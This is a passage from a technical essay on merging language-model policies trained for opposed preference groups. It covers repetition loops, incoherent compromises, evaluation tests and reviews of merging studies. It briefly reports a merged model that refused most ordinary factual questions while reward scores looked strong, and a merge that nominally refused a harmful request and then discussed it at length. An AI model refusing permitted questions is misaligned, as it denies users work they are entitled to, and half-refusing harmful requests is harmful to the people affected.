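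A repeating answer can still be correct. When Lin and colleagues merged two 14-billion-parameter models with task arithmetic, the merged model repeated itself in nearly every GSM8K answer, yet it solved 71% of the problems on a single attempt, down from about 94% for the originals. Given several attempts per problem, it solved 96% at least once, compared with 97.5% for each original, so it had kept most of the skill. One of their examples, from an SCE merge, suggests that this can happen when a model answers the question but fails to stop. The model wrote a correct function, then an instruction to repeat the passage until the space was full, then a marker that opens a new assistant turn, and finally an explanation of the function.

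These results are weaker evidence about opposed groups, because the models differed in skills. Lin and colleagues don't define their repetition rate. They also ran the competing methods at standard settings, so a smaller update might have prevented some of the loops. Their own method, which copies a small share of one model's parameters into the other, kept repetition at 0.2% in the 32-billion-parameter merge. Merging the plain and expert policies this way would probably protect the text, because it would leave most of one group's policy unchanged.

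Merging also seems to harm tool use. *Souper-Model* (2025) reports that TIES and DARE preserved some abilities but caused severe regressions in tool use. One DARE-TIES merge scored 0% on one measure and between 44% and 78% on four others. A call to an outside program has to follow an exact format, so one wrong token can make it useless, whereas a reader might not notice the same error in an essay.

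### How a compromise can become incoherent

When two policies' weights are close together, merging them roughly combines their predictions. A language model gives each candidate token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. For small changes in the weights, the logits change roughly in proportion, so the merged model's logits are close to a weighted average of the two policies' logits. Averaging logits amounts to multiplying probabilities:

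π_merge(t) ∝ π₁(t)^λ₁ · π₂(t)^λ₂,

where t is the next token. With equal weights, this is the geometric mean of the two probabilities, rescaled so that the results add up to one.

Suppose that two groups disagree about whether people who sleep badly should nap. A user asks, and the answer can open in three ways:

| First word | Policy A | Policy B | Geometric mean | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.212 | 0.447 |
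| No | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.212 | 0.447 |
| Perhaps | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.105 |

Each policy is nearly certain of its answer, but the merge has no settled view.

The even split is not itself a sign of interference. If each group policy is the best one for its own reward, with the same starting policy π₀ and the same penalty β, the formula from DPO gives

π₁^½ · π₂^½ ∝ π₀ · exp( (r₁ + r₂) / 2β ).

The right-hand side is the best policy for the groups' average reward. For one-word answers, ideal joint training would therefore produce the same probabilities as the merge, so the uncertainty comes from the groups' disagreement.

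Longer answers create a further problem, because the merge combines the policies again at every token. Suppose that after opening with "Yes", policy A argues for napping with probability 0.95. Policy B rarely opens with "Yes", but when it does, it argues for napping with probability 0.4 and against it with probability 0.6. The geometric mean then gives the merge a 22% chance of contradicting a "Yes" opening. If the same holds in reverse after "No", about 20% of the merge's answers contradict themselves.

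Choosing one whole policy by coin toss for each answer works much better. An answer that opens with "Yes" then nearly always comes from policy A, which goes on to defend it. Only 7.5% of answers contradict themselves, although the answers overall are just as divided between yes and no.

The result depends heavily on how policy B continues after "Yes", an opening it rarely produces. If B supported "Yes" as reliably as A does, the merge would contradict itself in only 4.5% of answers. But B has had little training on such continuations because few of its own answers start with "Yes", and merging adds no training that could correct the mixed answers.

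For the plain and expert groups, the disputed token may be the one that ends the answer. After two short sentences, the plain policy might stop with probability 0.9 and the expert policy with probability 0.001. The merge would stop only about 9% of the time. It would usually continue into the kind of long answer that the plain policy has rarely written, while the plain policy's weights still influenced every word.

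### Evidence on the token-level account

The probabilities in the example are invented, and the evidence for it is indirect. The closest case comes from *AlignMerge* (2025), which compares ways of merging a model trained for safety with one trained to be useful. In one failure it describes, a model produced by a simple merge nominally refuses a harmful request, then discusses at length what people typically do in such situations. The opening resembles the safety model's answers, and the rest resembles the useful model's. These are sample answers, though, and *AlignMerge* presents them to support its own merging method.

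Sharma, Padala and Subramanian (2026), in *DARTS*, provide evidence that merging errors build up over the course of a text. They merged three versions of Llama-2-7B, specialised in code, mathematics and following instructions, and measured how far the merged model's internal activations were from each original's at every token. The distance was often two to three times as large after the first 100 tokens as in the first 50. They attribute this growth to the way each token's activations depend on those of earlier tokens, so that earlier errors carry forward and new ones add to them.

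They also argue that the same error matters more at some tokens than at others. When a model gives several continuations similar probabilities, a small error can change which one it picks, and the rest of its output builds on that choice. When only one continuation is plausible, such as a closing bracket, the same error doesn't affect the choice.

This supports the idea that a merge can go wrong at a few decisive words. As a remedy, *DARTS* trains a small correction that concentrates on tokens where the original model is uncertain, but this might miss the words that matter most for opposed groups. In the napping example, both original models are confident about the first word and only the merge is uncertain, so the correction would give that word little weight.

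Blends can also behave well. *Continuous Language Model Interpolation Yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation* (Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) interpolated between models fine-tuned for different attributes of text and found that behaviour was predictable throughout the region between them. Most attributes had little effect on one another, with some exceptions. Attributes such as tone can take intermediate values, so a half-formal answer is still coherent. The same may be true of length and vocabulary for the plain and expert groups. An answer halfway between yes and no is harder to write, unless both policies already give a middle position a reasonable probability. For example, if one policy gave "yes" a probability of 0.75, the other gave "no" 0.75, and both gave "perhaps" 0.2, "perhaps" would narrowly become the merged policy's most likely opening.

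### Loops from updates that are too large

Blending opposite predictions makes the merged policy's predictions less confident, so it explains incoherence better than it explains repetition loops. Loops require overconfident next-token predictions, which an overly large weight update can produce.

Extrapolation shows this most simply. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) starts with a model before and after preference training, with weights θ_S and θ_A, and continues in the same direction:

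θ = θ_A + α(θ_A − θ_S).

The aim is to get the effect of more preference training without paying for it. By the same approximation as before, the odds of any choice between two continuations become

odds = odds_A^(1+α) / odds_S^α.

Extrapolation therefore strengthens every tendency that training strengthened, including bad ones. Suppose a model has just written a stock phrase and can either repeat it or move on. The starting model repeats it 50% of the time, and preference training has raised this to 80%, perhaps because annotators liked long answers.

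| Model | Chance of each further repeat | Average number of appearances |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 2 |
| Preference-trained policy | 80% | 5 |
| Extrapolation with α = 0.5 | 89% | 9 |
| Sum of two such updates | 94% | 17 |

The last row applies to task arithmetic with λ = 1 when both group policies have picked up the same habit. This merge doubles the shared part of the update and cancels the opposed part, so it could lose everything that distinguished the plain group from the expert group and exaggerate a fault they had in common. An equal linear merge would leave the chance of a repeat at 80%.

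Lin and colleagues offer a related explanation, that methods which change most of the parameters collapse the entropy of the model's predictions, meaning its uncertainty about the next token. They support this with a theorem but don't measure the collapse. The theorem shows only that entropy falls by at most an amount proportional to the size of the weight change, so a large change allows a collapse but doesn't necessarily cause one. The proof also treats the weights as if they were the model's logits.

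They did measure how far merging moved the weights. In one middle layer, the standard methods rotated the main directions of the weights by nearly 80 degrees, while their own method rotated them by less than 40. This is consistent with distance being a cause of loops. The approximation behind the calculations above may therefore be poor for merges that move the weights this far.

### Testing the text

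A useful test compares the merged model with the base model and both group policies, using the same prompts and decoding settings. Unmerged models also get stuck repeating themselves, and *LZ Penalty* (2025) documents a loop from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model, inside a programming tool. A few loops in a merged model's answers are therefore weak evidence that merging caused them, unless the models that went into it loop less often.

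**Repetition.** For each answer, the developer can compute

repetition = 1 − (distinct four-word sequences) / (all four-word sequences).

A 100-word answer that repeats a ten-word sentence ten times has 97 four-word sequences, of which 10 are distinct, so its score is 0.90. The average over all answers can hide a few bad ones, so it is better to find the score that only 1% of the group policies' answers exceed and count how many of the merged policy's answers exceed it. Long answers reuse more phrases, so the comparison should cover answers of similar length, or only the first 200 words of each.

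The share of answers that reach the length limit shows whether the merged policy has trouble ending its answers. A change in average length is harder to interpret, because the plain and expert groups also disagree about length.

Perplexity measures how unpredictable the merged policy's answers are to a separate language model. Incoherent text has high perplexity, but a loop has very low perplexity because each repeat is easy to predict, so the developer should check for both extremes. Using the base model to compute perplexity would favour merges that resemble it.

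To detect contradictions within an answer, human readers, or a language model whose verdicts people have spot-checked, can record the position the answer opens with and whether the rest supports it. An answer contradicts itself if it recommends napping and later tells the same reader never to nap, but not if it only qualifies the recommendation, for example by saying to keep naps under half an hour.

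To test stability across paraphrases, the developer asks the same question in ten wordings and records the position each time. In the napping example, two answers from policy A would open the same way 82% of the time, compared with 41% for the merge and 45% for the coin toss. The merge and the coin toss score nearly the same, although the merge contradicts itself almost three times as often. The test only measures whether a policy keeps the same position across wordings, so the developer can find contradictions within an answer only by reading it.

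The developer should check the worst 5% of answers for each group as well as the average. Broken text lowers both groups' scores on the same prompts, whereas a disputed position usually raises one and lowers the other.

Finally, the developer can generate the answers again with a penalty on repetition or a block on repeated four-token sequences. Tsoi and Dönmez found that this changed their conclusions on one data set and barely affected scores on the other. If the answers become good, the merged model still has the skills and looping was its main problem, but if it starts rambling instead, the damage is more serious. The developer needs to use the same settings for all the models, because these controls can also harm good text, such as code or a list that has to repeat a name.

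### Telling cancellation from incoherence

Both cancellation and incoherence can leave a merged model without a clear position, and the best way to tell them apart is to compare the merged model with the base model. If the base model was divided between yes and no, two opposite updates may have cancelled. The merged model will then give much the same answers as the base model and contradict itself about as often. An incoherent merged model contradicts itself more often than the base model does.

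The merged model and the base model have to be compared answer by answer. Suppose the base model scores 45 on every prompt, and the merge scores 60 on half of them and 30 on the other half. The averages are equal, but the updates haven't cancelled out. Merges often end up with about the same average as the base model. Hitit et al. (2026), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, found that methods designed to limit interference typically brought no notable improvement over the base model. The average alone can't show whether the updates cancelled out or did as much harm as good.

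A more direct measure is to run the base model, the merge and the group policies over the same answers and compare their next-token probabilities. The developer calculates the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the merge and of each group policy from the base model. If the group policies' changes have cancelled out, the merge's divergence is close to zero and far below that of either group policy. A large divergence together with poor text suggests interference.

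| Merge compared with the other models | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Predictions, answers and contradictions all close to the base model's | Cancellation |
| Coherent answers, but the position changes between paraphrases more than the base model's | Both groups' positions survive, as in a coin toss |
| More contradictions than the base model or either group policy | Incoherent compromise |
| More loops than the other models, and fewer at a smaller λ | Update too large |
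| Scores and answers close to one group policy's | One policy has taken over |

The last pattern appears in the results of Lin and colleagues, who merged Mistral-7B-Instruct with a mathematics model that was weaker on all four tests. The TIES merge scored 14.8, 46.6, 19.4 and 0.0, very close to the mathematics model's 15.0, 46.7, 19.1 and 0.2. The instruction model had scored 46.8 on the first test, GSM8K. A developer who saw only the merge's low scores might blame interference, although the merge had apparently reproduced the weaker model.

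## Whether conflict-resolving merges rescue strongly opposed groups

TIES, DARE and the singular-vector methods were built to merge models with different skills, so we can't tell from their results there whether they help groups that want opposite things. A merge should count as a rescue only if it scores higher for each group than both the base model, which needs no further training, and a plain average, which needs no conflict-resolving steps. Its scores should also come close to those from joint training.

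In the earlier table, the base model scored 45 for each group and joint training scored 65. A TIES merge that scored 64 for both groups would count as a rescue. A merge that scored 80 for the plain group and 30 for the expert group would not, even though its average of 55 is well above the base model's.

Joint training can't meet the first criterion either when groups disagree about everything, so a developer should check its results before blaming the merging method.

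### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

The fullest comparison, in *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), involves fairly mild disagreements. The researchers used DPO to train five policies from each of two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B: one for helpfulness, one for honesty, one for harmlessness, and two on data that covered helpfulness and one of the other qualities. They then merged each model's five policies with twelve methods.

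They also trained single policies on mixtures of the same data, which is the closest their experiments come to joint training. The best mixture used Hummer, a method that selects preference data by how much the data sets conflict.

| Policy | Llama: helpful | Llama: honest | Llama: harmless | Mistral: helpful | Mistral: honest | Mistral: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.8 | 53.5 | 59.1 | 41.7 | 62.2 | 76.4 |
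| Plain average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 66.6 | 42.4 | 60.6 | 77.2 |
| Task arithmetic | 58.8 | 57.3 | 59.8 | 42.6 | 61.0 | 77.5 |
| TIES | 58.8 | 54.3 | 59.1 | 42.4 | 58.7 | 81.6 |
| DARE | 59.6 | 57.0 | 65.3 | 42.6 | 61.1 | 77.4 |
| DARE-TIES | 59.6 | 56.0 | 64.5 | 42.5 | 59.3 | 82.1 |
| TSV-M | 59.3 | 56.2 | 78.6 | 43.0 | 61.1 | 80.9 |
| Best data mixture | 60.4 | 55.6 | 73.2 | 42.5 | 62.1 | 78.6 |

TSV-M, which rotates the policies' strongest components apart before adding them, had the best overall average of the twelve methods on both models. Yang and colleagues conclude that merging balances the three qualities better than mixing data, and that a merge works because it resolves conflicts between parameters.

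The results are less clear under the stricter test, which compares each quality separately. No conflict-resolving method beat both the starting model and the plain average on every quality, on either Llama or Mistral. On Llama, TSV-M beat the starting model on all three qualities but was less helpful and less honest than the plain average. On Mistral, it beat the plain average on all three but was less honest than the starting model. Some of the misses were tiny. Breadcrumbs, which discards the largest and smallest weight changes, fell short on Llama by 0.07 points of helpfulness.

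On Mistral, all three data mixtures also scored below the starting model on honesty, so merging is not the only possible cause of the loss. The mixtures lost less, though, scoring about 62.0, compared with 61.1 for TSV-M and 58.7 for TIES.

#### A trade-off inside the harmlessness score

The harmlessness score is the average of two tests that can pull in opposite directions. Salad-Bench tests whether a model responds safely to harmful requests, and OR-Bench tests whether it avoids refusing harmless ones. We can think of these as the wishes of two groups, one that wants a cautious model and one that is tired of needless refusals. On Llama, the results were:

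| Policy | Safe responses (Salad-Bench) | Avoiding needless refusals (OR-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 91.2 | 27.0 |
| Plain average | 91.7 | 41.5 |
| TIES | 89.1 | 29.1 |
| TSV-M | 89.4 | 67.8 |
| Best data mixture | 92.1 | 50.1 |

Plain averaging improved on the starting model for both groups. TSV-M improved results far more for the second group but slightly worsened them for the first. Its lead in the overall average depends on this trade-off. If Salad-Bench alone measured harmlessness, the average over the three qualities would be 69.7 for plain averaging and 68.3 for TSV-M.

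On Mistral, TSV-M and TIES each beat the starting model and the plain average on both tests. This is the best evidence in the study for conflict-resolving merges, although the honesty results count against it.

#### How opposed the policies were

Yang and colleagues report that training for honesty and training for harmlessness weaken each other. On Mistral, honesty training raised honesty by 3.0 points and lowered harmlessness by 4.0, while harmlessness training lowered honesty by 3.2. But honesty training also raised the Salad-Bench score from 78.1 to 84.0, and the 4.0-point fall in harmlessness came entirely from needless refusals.

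The five policies also had a lot in common. Yang and colleagues note that modern preference datasets reward helpfulness whatever the dataset's stated purpose, so all the task vectors partly encode helpfulness. In the earlier example's terms, q is large and s is small.

A second experiment on Llama compared one policy trained on three data sets in turn with merges of separately trained policies. Here TSV-M did beat the starting model, the plain average and the sequentially trained policy on all three qualities. On honesty, however, it beat the starting model by only 0.3 points, and a linear merge with different weights did better. All three data sets covered helpfulness, so TSV-M succeeded here with policies that had even more in common.

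Another problem for our two groups is that the helpfulness score mostly measures mathematics, knowledge and programming. Only one of its eight benchmarks, MT-Bench, scores conversation, and MT-Bench's score out of ten is averaged with percentages, so a large change in style would barely affect the overall score.

### Fine-tuned models picked at random

Hitit et al. tested merging on a more varied set of models, whose training objectives might overlap or conflict. They took four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and twelve publicly available fine-tuned versions of each. They merged random subsets of these fine-tuned versions using six methods and scored the results on sixteen standard benchmarks.

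The table gives the share of merges that beat the base model and the average change in accuracy, in points.

| Method | 2 models | 4 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 49%, −0.02 | 88%, +0.50 | 100%, +1.02 |
| TIES | 78%, +0.11 | 85%, +0.14 | 75%, +0.13 |
| Model Stock | 53%, +0.02 | 77%, +0.06 | 100%, +0.13 |
| TSV-M | 22%, −1.41 | 22%, −1.75 | 0%, −2.36 |
| Iso-C | 33%, −0.47 | 30%, −1.23 | 0%, −5.36 |
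| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | 23%, −4.52 | 58%, −2.55 | 100%, +1.07 |

Model Stock moves the average back towards the base model when the fine-tuned models' updates point in different directions. Iso-C gives every component of the merged update the same strength, while Subspace Boosting strengthens only the weaker components. The last column is based on only four merges, one for each base model.

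Hitit et al. conclude that task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest of the six methods, is the only one that reliably yields gains, and that current methods mostly fail to extract useful changes from varied and possibly conflicting models. The first column matters most for a developer with two groups, and there task arithmetic beat the base model in no more than about half the samples. It did so in every sample only when six or more models were merged.

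TIES did only slightly better than task arithmetic on pairs. Hitit et al. ran it with λ = 0.1, a tenth of the scale Yadav et al. recommend, and kept only the largest 10% of changes. An update that small will stay near the base model whether or not it resolves any conflicts. Hitit et al. chose these settings after trying others, and attribute some of TIES's instability to its sensitivity to the size of the task vectors.

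TSV-M ranked first in the comparison by Yang and colleagues but was one of the worst methods in the one by Hitit et al. One likely reason is that Yang and colleagues trained all their policies with the same algorithm from the same instruction-tuned model, while Hitit et al. merged publicly uploaded models. With those models, TSV-M and Iso-C often moved the weights 100 to 300 units from the base model, compared with less than 50 for the other methods. Hitit et al. suggest that this took the merged models out of the region where averaging is safe.

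The study can't show how conflict itself affects merging, because the subsets were random and the results aren't broken down by how much the models conflicted. The benchmarks also have right answers, so they don't measure preferences. The study compared merges with the base model and the best individual fine-tuned model, but not with joint training.

### Policies trained on reversed preferences

Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, trained pairs of policies on opposite preferences. They used DPO to train one policy on helpfulness comparisons and another on the same comparisons with the preferred and rejected responses swapped in every pair. They did the same for harmlessness. The base models were two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

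If the two policies in such a pair each belonged to a different group, the groups would disagree on every comparison, and their rewards would have no common part.

But Liang and colleagues never averaged the opposites. They subtracted one from the other to get a preference vector,

φ = θ₊ − θ₋,

where θ₊ is the policy trained on the original labels and θ₋ is the policy trained on the swapped ones. They then added the vectors for helpfulness and harmlessness to the base model. The final merge therefore combines two aims that are largely compatible, and uses each aim's opposite to sharpen it.

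#### What the opposite vectors share

The cosine between the opposite task vectors was −0.61 to −0.71 on the Llama models and about −0.5 on Mistral. The first DPO step would push the two policies in exactly opposite directions (a cosine of −1), so training must have added something that both policies share. If the vectors are equally long, averaging them would produce an update 38% to 52% as long as either one.

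The two groups agree on nothing, so the half of the update that survives the merge can't be an agreement between them. It might reflect the texts that both policies trained on, or some side effect of DPO. The best compromise for these groups is to change nothing, but a developer who saw half of the update survive might think that the merge had found common ground.

Training on opposite preferences can also produce strongly opposed weight changes under one algorithm and similar ones under another. Across three random seeds on the larger Llama model, DPO gave nearly the same task vector each time, with an average cosine above 0.99, so the negative cosine between opposites is not due to the choice of seed. With PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, the cosine between seeds was around 0.9 for each policy's task vector but only 0.26 for the helpfulness preference vector. This suggests that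 the PPO-trained opposites shared most of their changes, and that subtracting one from the other left mostly noise.

#### The ablation

Liang and colleagues tested whether the opposites were useful by comparing the full method with a merge of only the two positive task vectors. On the larger Llama model, adding the opposites raised the helpfulness score from 1.45 to 2.00 and the harmlessness score from 1.27 to 3.25. Both scores also rose on the other two models, although helpfulness on the smaller Llama rose by only 0.015.

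They take this as evidence that the opposite policies contain extra information, but the size of the update could also be the cause. If the positive and negative task vectors are equally long, the cosines they report make θ₊ − θ₋ about 1.7 to 1.85 times as long as the positive vector. The full method therefore moved the model much further, and the ablation doesn't show what the positive vectors would achieve at the same length.

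#### Comparison with averaging and joint training

The main comparison includes a plain average of two PPO-trained policies, as in rewarded soups, and several jointly trained policies. The table shows results for the larger Llama model. The first two columns are reward model scores, and the third is GPT-4o's average rating, from 0 to 1, of how much the model refused to answer 817 ordinary factual questions.

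| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average (PPO) | 1.81 | 5.57 | 0.19 |
| Joint training (Safe-RLHF, PPO) | 1.58 | 5.44 | 0.21 |
| Joint training (BFPO, DPO) | 0.74 | −1.59 | 0.07 |
| Preference vectors (DPO) | 2.00 | 3.25 | 0.10 |
| Preference vectors (PPO) | 2.47 | 5.93 | 0.70 |

The DPO version was more helpful but less harmless than the plain average, and the same was true on the other two models. In a small human evaluation, it won 78% of comparisons on helpfulness and 52% on harmlessness, while the plain average won 38% and 59%.

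The PPO version refused most ordinary questions, a failure that any user would notice but that the reward scores did not reflect. By those scores alone, it appears to be a complete rescue, since it beat both the plain average and Safe-RLHF on both qualities, on all three base models. Qing and colleagues similarly found merges that produced broken text despite improved averages.

Liang and colleagues found little trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, which they attribute to the partial alignment of the two aims. The preference vectors for the two had a cosine similarity of 0.34 to 0.40. On the smaller Llama model, they also added vectors for honesty and psychological support. With all four vectors, every score stayed above the base model's, but adding psychological support lowered honesty. The honesty score fell from 0.35 to −0.07 when the honesty vector was included, and from −1.17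 to −1.86 when it was not, which is below the base model's −1.58.

### High and low versions of a personality trait

In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) also trained models toward opposite traits, this time by supervised fine-tuning. For each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), they trained a high version and a low version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 dialogues each. They repeated this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

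Fine-tuning shifted extraversion in the intended directions. On a questionnaire that GPT-4o scored on a five-point scale, the base Llama model got 2.80 for extraversion, the model tuned for high extraversion got 4.48, and the model tuned for low extraversion got 1.95.

Sun and colleagues report cosines above 0.3 across the ten vectors, so the high and low vectors do not point in opposite directions. They attribute this to a skill all ten models learned, which is talking like a person with a personality. If two vectors have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.3, their average keeps 81% of that length. An equal merge of the extravert and the introvert would therefore change the model a good deal, but could still leave it with neither personality.

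#### Merging five traits at once

Sun and colleagues' formula for merging several traits sums over all ten vectors, but they seem to have used only one pole of each trait, because they made 32 merges at each scale, the number of ways to choose high or low for five traits. If so, no merge combined an extravert vector with an introvert vector. This is the same design as in *Personalized Soups*, where one answer could satisfy every preference in the merge.

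They measured success by the correlation between the scale of each trait's vector and the model's questionnaire score for that trait. For a single vector, the correlation was above 0.9. With five vectors, the average was much lower:

| Method | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| TIES | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Task arithmetic with DARE | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| TIES with DARE | 0.62 | 0.61 |
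| Describing the personality in the prompt | 0.83 | 0.88 |

TIES did no better than simple addition on Llama and much worse on Qwen. DARE helped in every case, and Sun and colleagues credit it with reducing interference between overlapping vectors. However, it improved task arithmetic only modestly, and the results may favour DARE because they chose its settings by comparing the same kind of correlation on merges of five vectors.

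None of the merges worked nearly as well as simply describing the personality in the prompt. A correlation shows that the score moved in the requested direction, but not that a user who wanted an introvert would prefer the result to the base model.

#### Subtracting a pole

Sun and colleagues came closest to testing opposites when they subtracted each vector from the base model. Subtracting the high-extraversion vector lowered the extraversion score from 2.80 to 1.35, as expected. Subtracting the low-extraversion vector should have raised the base model's score, but left it nearly unchanged at 2.75.

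The other traits followed the same pattern. Subtracting a low vector lowered all five scores in Sun and colleagues' table, although they write that it increased the score. The scores fell less than they did after subtracting the high vector, so the vectors did contain some information about the trait.

The split into a shared part a and an opposed part c explains both results. Subtracting the high vector gives −a − c, and subtracting the low vector gives −a + c. Both subtractions remove a, which lowered both scores, and the c terms account for the gap between them. The models' answers support this reading. Some of the altered models began to say that, as an AI, they had no feelings, because removing the shared part had damaged their ability to play a person at all.

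An equal merge of the two poles would do the reverse, adding a and cancelling c. It would likely produce a model that talks more like a person but has no strong trait. For users who disagree about extraversion but all want natural conversation, that might be an improvement on the base model, and a plain average would be enough to produce it.

### Positive and negative film reviews

In an older experiment, reported in *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 Large on positive film reviews and another on negative ones. They then averaged the two models' weights in different proportions and generated short continuations from the resulting models.

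Perplexity and a grammar score stayed stable from the negative model to the positive one, so the text did not break down at any point between them. The probability of positive text rose smoothly. After "The movie was", each favourable word became gradually more likely and each unfavourable word gradually less likely.

The merged models also kept what the two fine-tuned models had in common. Rofin and colleagues measured the loss on unseen positive and negative reviews separately. Both losses were lower along the line through the two fine-tuned models than along a parallel line through the base model. They attribute this to the style of film reviews, which both models had learned. If we treat the two sets of reviews as two groups, merging opposed models appears to improve on the base model for each group.

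The most direct support for merging opposed models comes from this study, which used a linear merge. It did not include a jointly trained model, or TIES or DARE, which hadn't been published yet. The linear merge also produced no broken text that a better method could have fixed.

The result may not extend to chat models. The continuations were at most 30 tokens long, so a model had little room to praise a film and then condemn it. A model stuck in a loop would also be hard to detect, because repetition lowers perplexity. The models imitated reviews instead of learning from anyone's preferences, so nobody judged whether a lukewarm review satisfied either side.

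### Models trained on political camps

The best test would be to merge policies trained for real groups with opposed judgments. Researchers have trained such policies but do not seem to have merged them.

*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) describes left-leaning and right-leaning versions of Phi-3.5 and Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 5,000 statements from each side's election manifestos about issues that divide the parties, such as privatisation. Since each pair shares a base model and the weights are open, anyone could repeat the training and average the resulting models.

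*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) describes LeftWingGPT, trained on left-leaning publications and authors, and RightWingGPT, trained on right-leaning ones. A third model, DepolarizingGPT, was trained on writing from a think tank, the Institute for Cultural Evolution, and on a book about developmental politics. It would be an interesting comparison for a merge of the other two, because it learned a middle position from texts that express one. But the models were fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, which doesn't release the weights, so they can't be merged.

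A search for merges of politically opposed models found none, but it was narrow and did not cover national or demographic groups, so such merges may well exist. Merging the manifesto models would still be an imperfect test, because a manifesto shows what a party wants to tell voters, and the party's supporters may judge a chatbot's answers quite differently.

### The optimistic and the sceptical reading

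Opposed policies may share more than their groups' disagreement suggests, and merging may preserve what they share. The film-review models kept their common style, and the personality vectors had a large common part. Yang and colleagues found merges that improved several qualities at once.

Conflict-resolving merges may have succeeded because the aims were compatible. Helpfulness and harmlessness overlap, as Liang and colleagues point out, and a person can be both extraverted and conscientious. When researchers trained models on directly opposed preferences, they subtracted one model from the other. Rame and colleagues had already found that merging did worse relative to joint training when the rewards were less similar.

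The optimistic and sceptical readings are easier to reconcile than they seem, because the first mostly concerns the part the groups share and the second the part on which they are opposed. The evidence for the optimistic reading doesn't support conflict-resolving methods in particular, because an equal average already keeps the shared part and none of these experiments shows that TIES leaves two strongly opposed groups both better off.

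None of these studies showed TIES or DARE failing to merge two directly opposed preference policies, so a rescue is undemonstrated but not ruled out. For now, a developer with a plain group and an expert group has good reason to try a linear merge first, but no good reason to expect TIES to recover what the linear merge loses.

A fairly small experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could take one set of comparisons in which the better answer is more accurate, and another in which the answers differ only in length. The groups' labels would be the same on the first set and opposite on the second. Researchers could vary how strongly the groups disagree by changing the size of each set.

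The researchers could train a policy for each group with several random seeds, then compare the base model, a tuned linear merge, TIES, DARE and joint training. They would score each for both groups and check the text for loops and contradictions. Optimists about conflict-resolving methods would expect TIES or DARE to beat the linear merge for both groups, and to keep that advantage as the second set grows. Sceptics would expect any advantage to disappear or to benefit one group at the other's expense.

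## Changing the training, or keeping the policies separate

When a linear merge falls short, a developer can train the policies differently so that they merge better, or skip merging and keep a separate policy for each group. Both are alternatives to finding a more sophisticated merging formula.

### Training each policy on both rewards

In the merges described so far, each policy usually learned from one group's reward alone. With Bone Soups, Xie and colleagues train every policy on a mixture of all the rewards, in which one reward dominates. If the dominant weight is 0.6, the two policies for the plain and expert groups train on

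h₁ = 0.6r₁ + 0.4r₂ and h₂ = 0.4r₁ + 0.6r₂.

To serve the groups with weights μ₁ and μ₂, the developer looks for merging weights that turn these mixtures back into the desired reward, so that λ₁h₁ + λ₂h₂ = μ₁r₁ + μ₂r₂. In matrix form, this is Bλ = μ, where the columns of B are the two mixtures. Inverting B gives the merging weights:

| B | B⁻¹ |
|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 3, −2 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | −2, 3 |

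Hence λ₁ = 3μ₁ − 2μ₂ and λ₂ = 3μ₂ − 2μ₁.

| Group weights (plain, expert) | Merging weights |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 1, 0 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 3, −2 |

As long as the plain group's weight is between 0.4 and 0.6, the merge is an ordinary average. Outside that range, one merging weight is negative and the merge extrapolates beyond the two policies. Xie and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it reaches policies an average can't. But extrapolating also magnifies errors from training. If each training run leaves an independent random error of the same size, merging weights of 3 and −2 make the error about 3.6 times as large, while equal weights reduce it to 0.7 times its size. Bone Soups is therefore better suited to compromises than to recovering the policy one group would want for itself.

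The split of the rewards into a shared part q and an opposed part s shows why the mixtures might help. Since r₁ = q + s and r₂ = q − s, the training rewards are

h₁ = q + 0.2s and h₂ = q − 0.2s.

Both policies learn the shared part at full strength and the disputed part at a fifth of its strength. They should end up closer together than two specialists would, and each training step reflects both groups' preferences. In the earlier example where one group's reward was steeper, merging two such policies equally gives (2, −0.58), almost exactly the best point. When the groups want opposite things with equal strength, the best single policy is still the base model, so Bone Soups can only recover that model.

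The drawback is that the groups no longer train separately. The hospital and the patients' association from the first section could still keep their records private, but each would need the other's reward model during training. Adding a third group also changes every mixture, because Xie and colleagues divide the non-dominant weight equally among the other rewards. Following their method would therefore mean retraining all the policies.

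### How Bone Soups compared with rewarded soups

Xie and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. They used T5-large for long-form question answering and Llama-2-7B for the assistant and summary tasks. The scores are hypervolumes, and higher is better.

| Task | Rewards | Rewarded soups | Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | Factuality, relevance | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Long answers | Completeness, relevance | 0.82 | 0.86 |
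| Long answers | Factuality, completeness | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Assistant | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| Assistant | Helpfulness, humour | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Reddit summaries | Faithfulness, general preference | 0.61 | 1.12 |

Bone Soups did better on all six pairs, and its advantage on long answers held across three random seeds. On the long-answer task, its front came close to joint training's for one pair and passed it for the other two.

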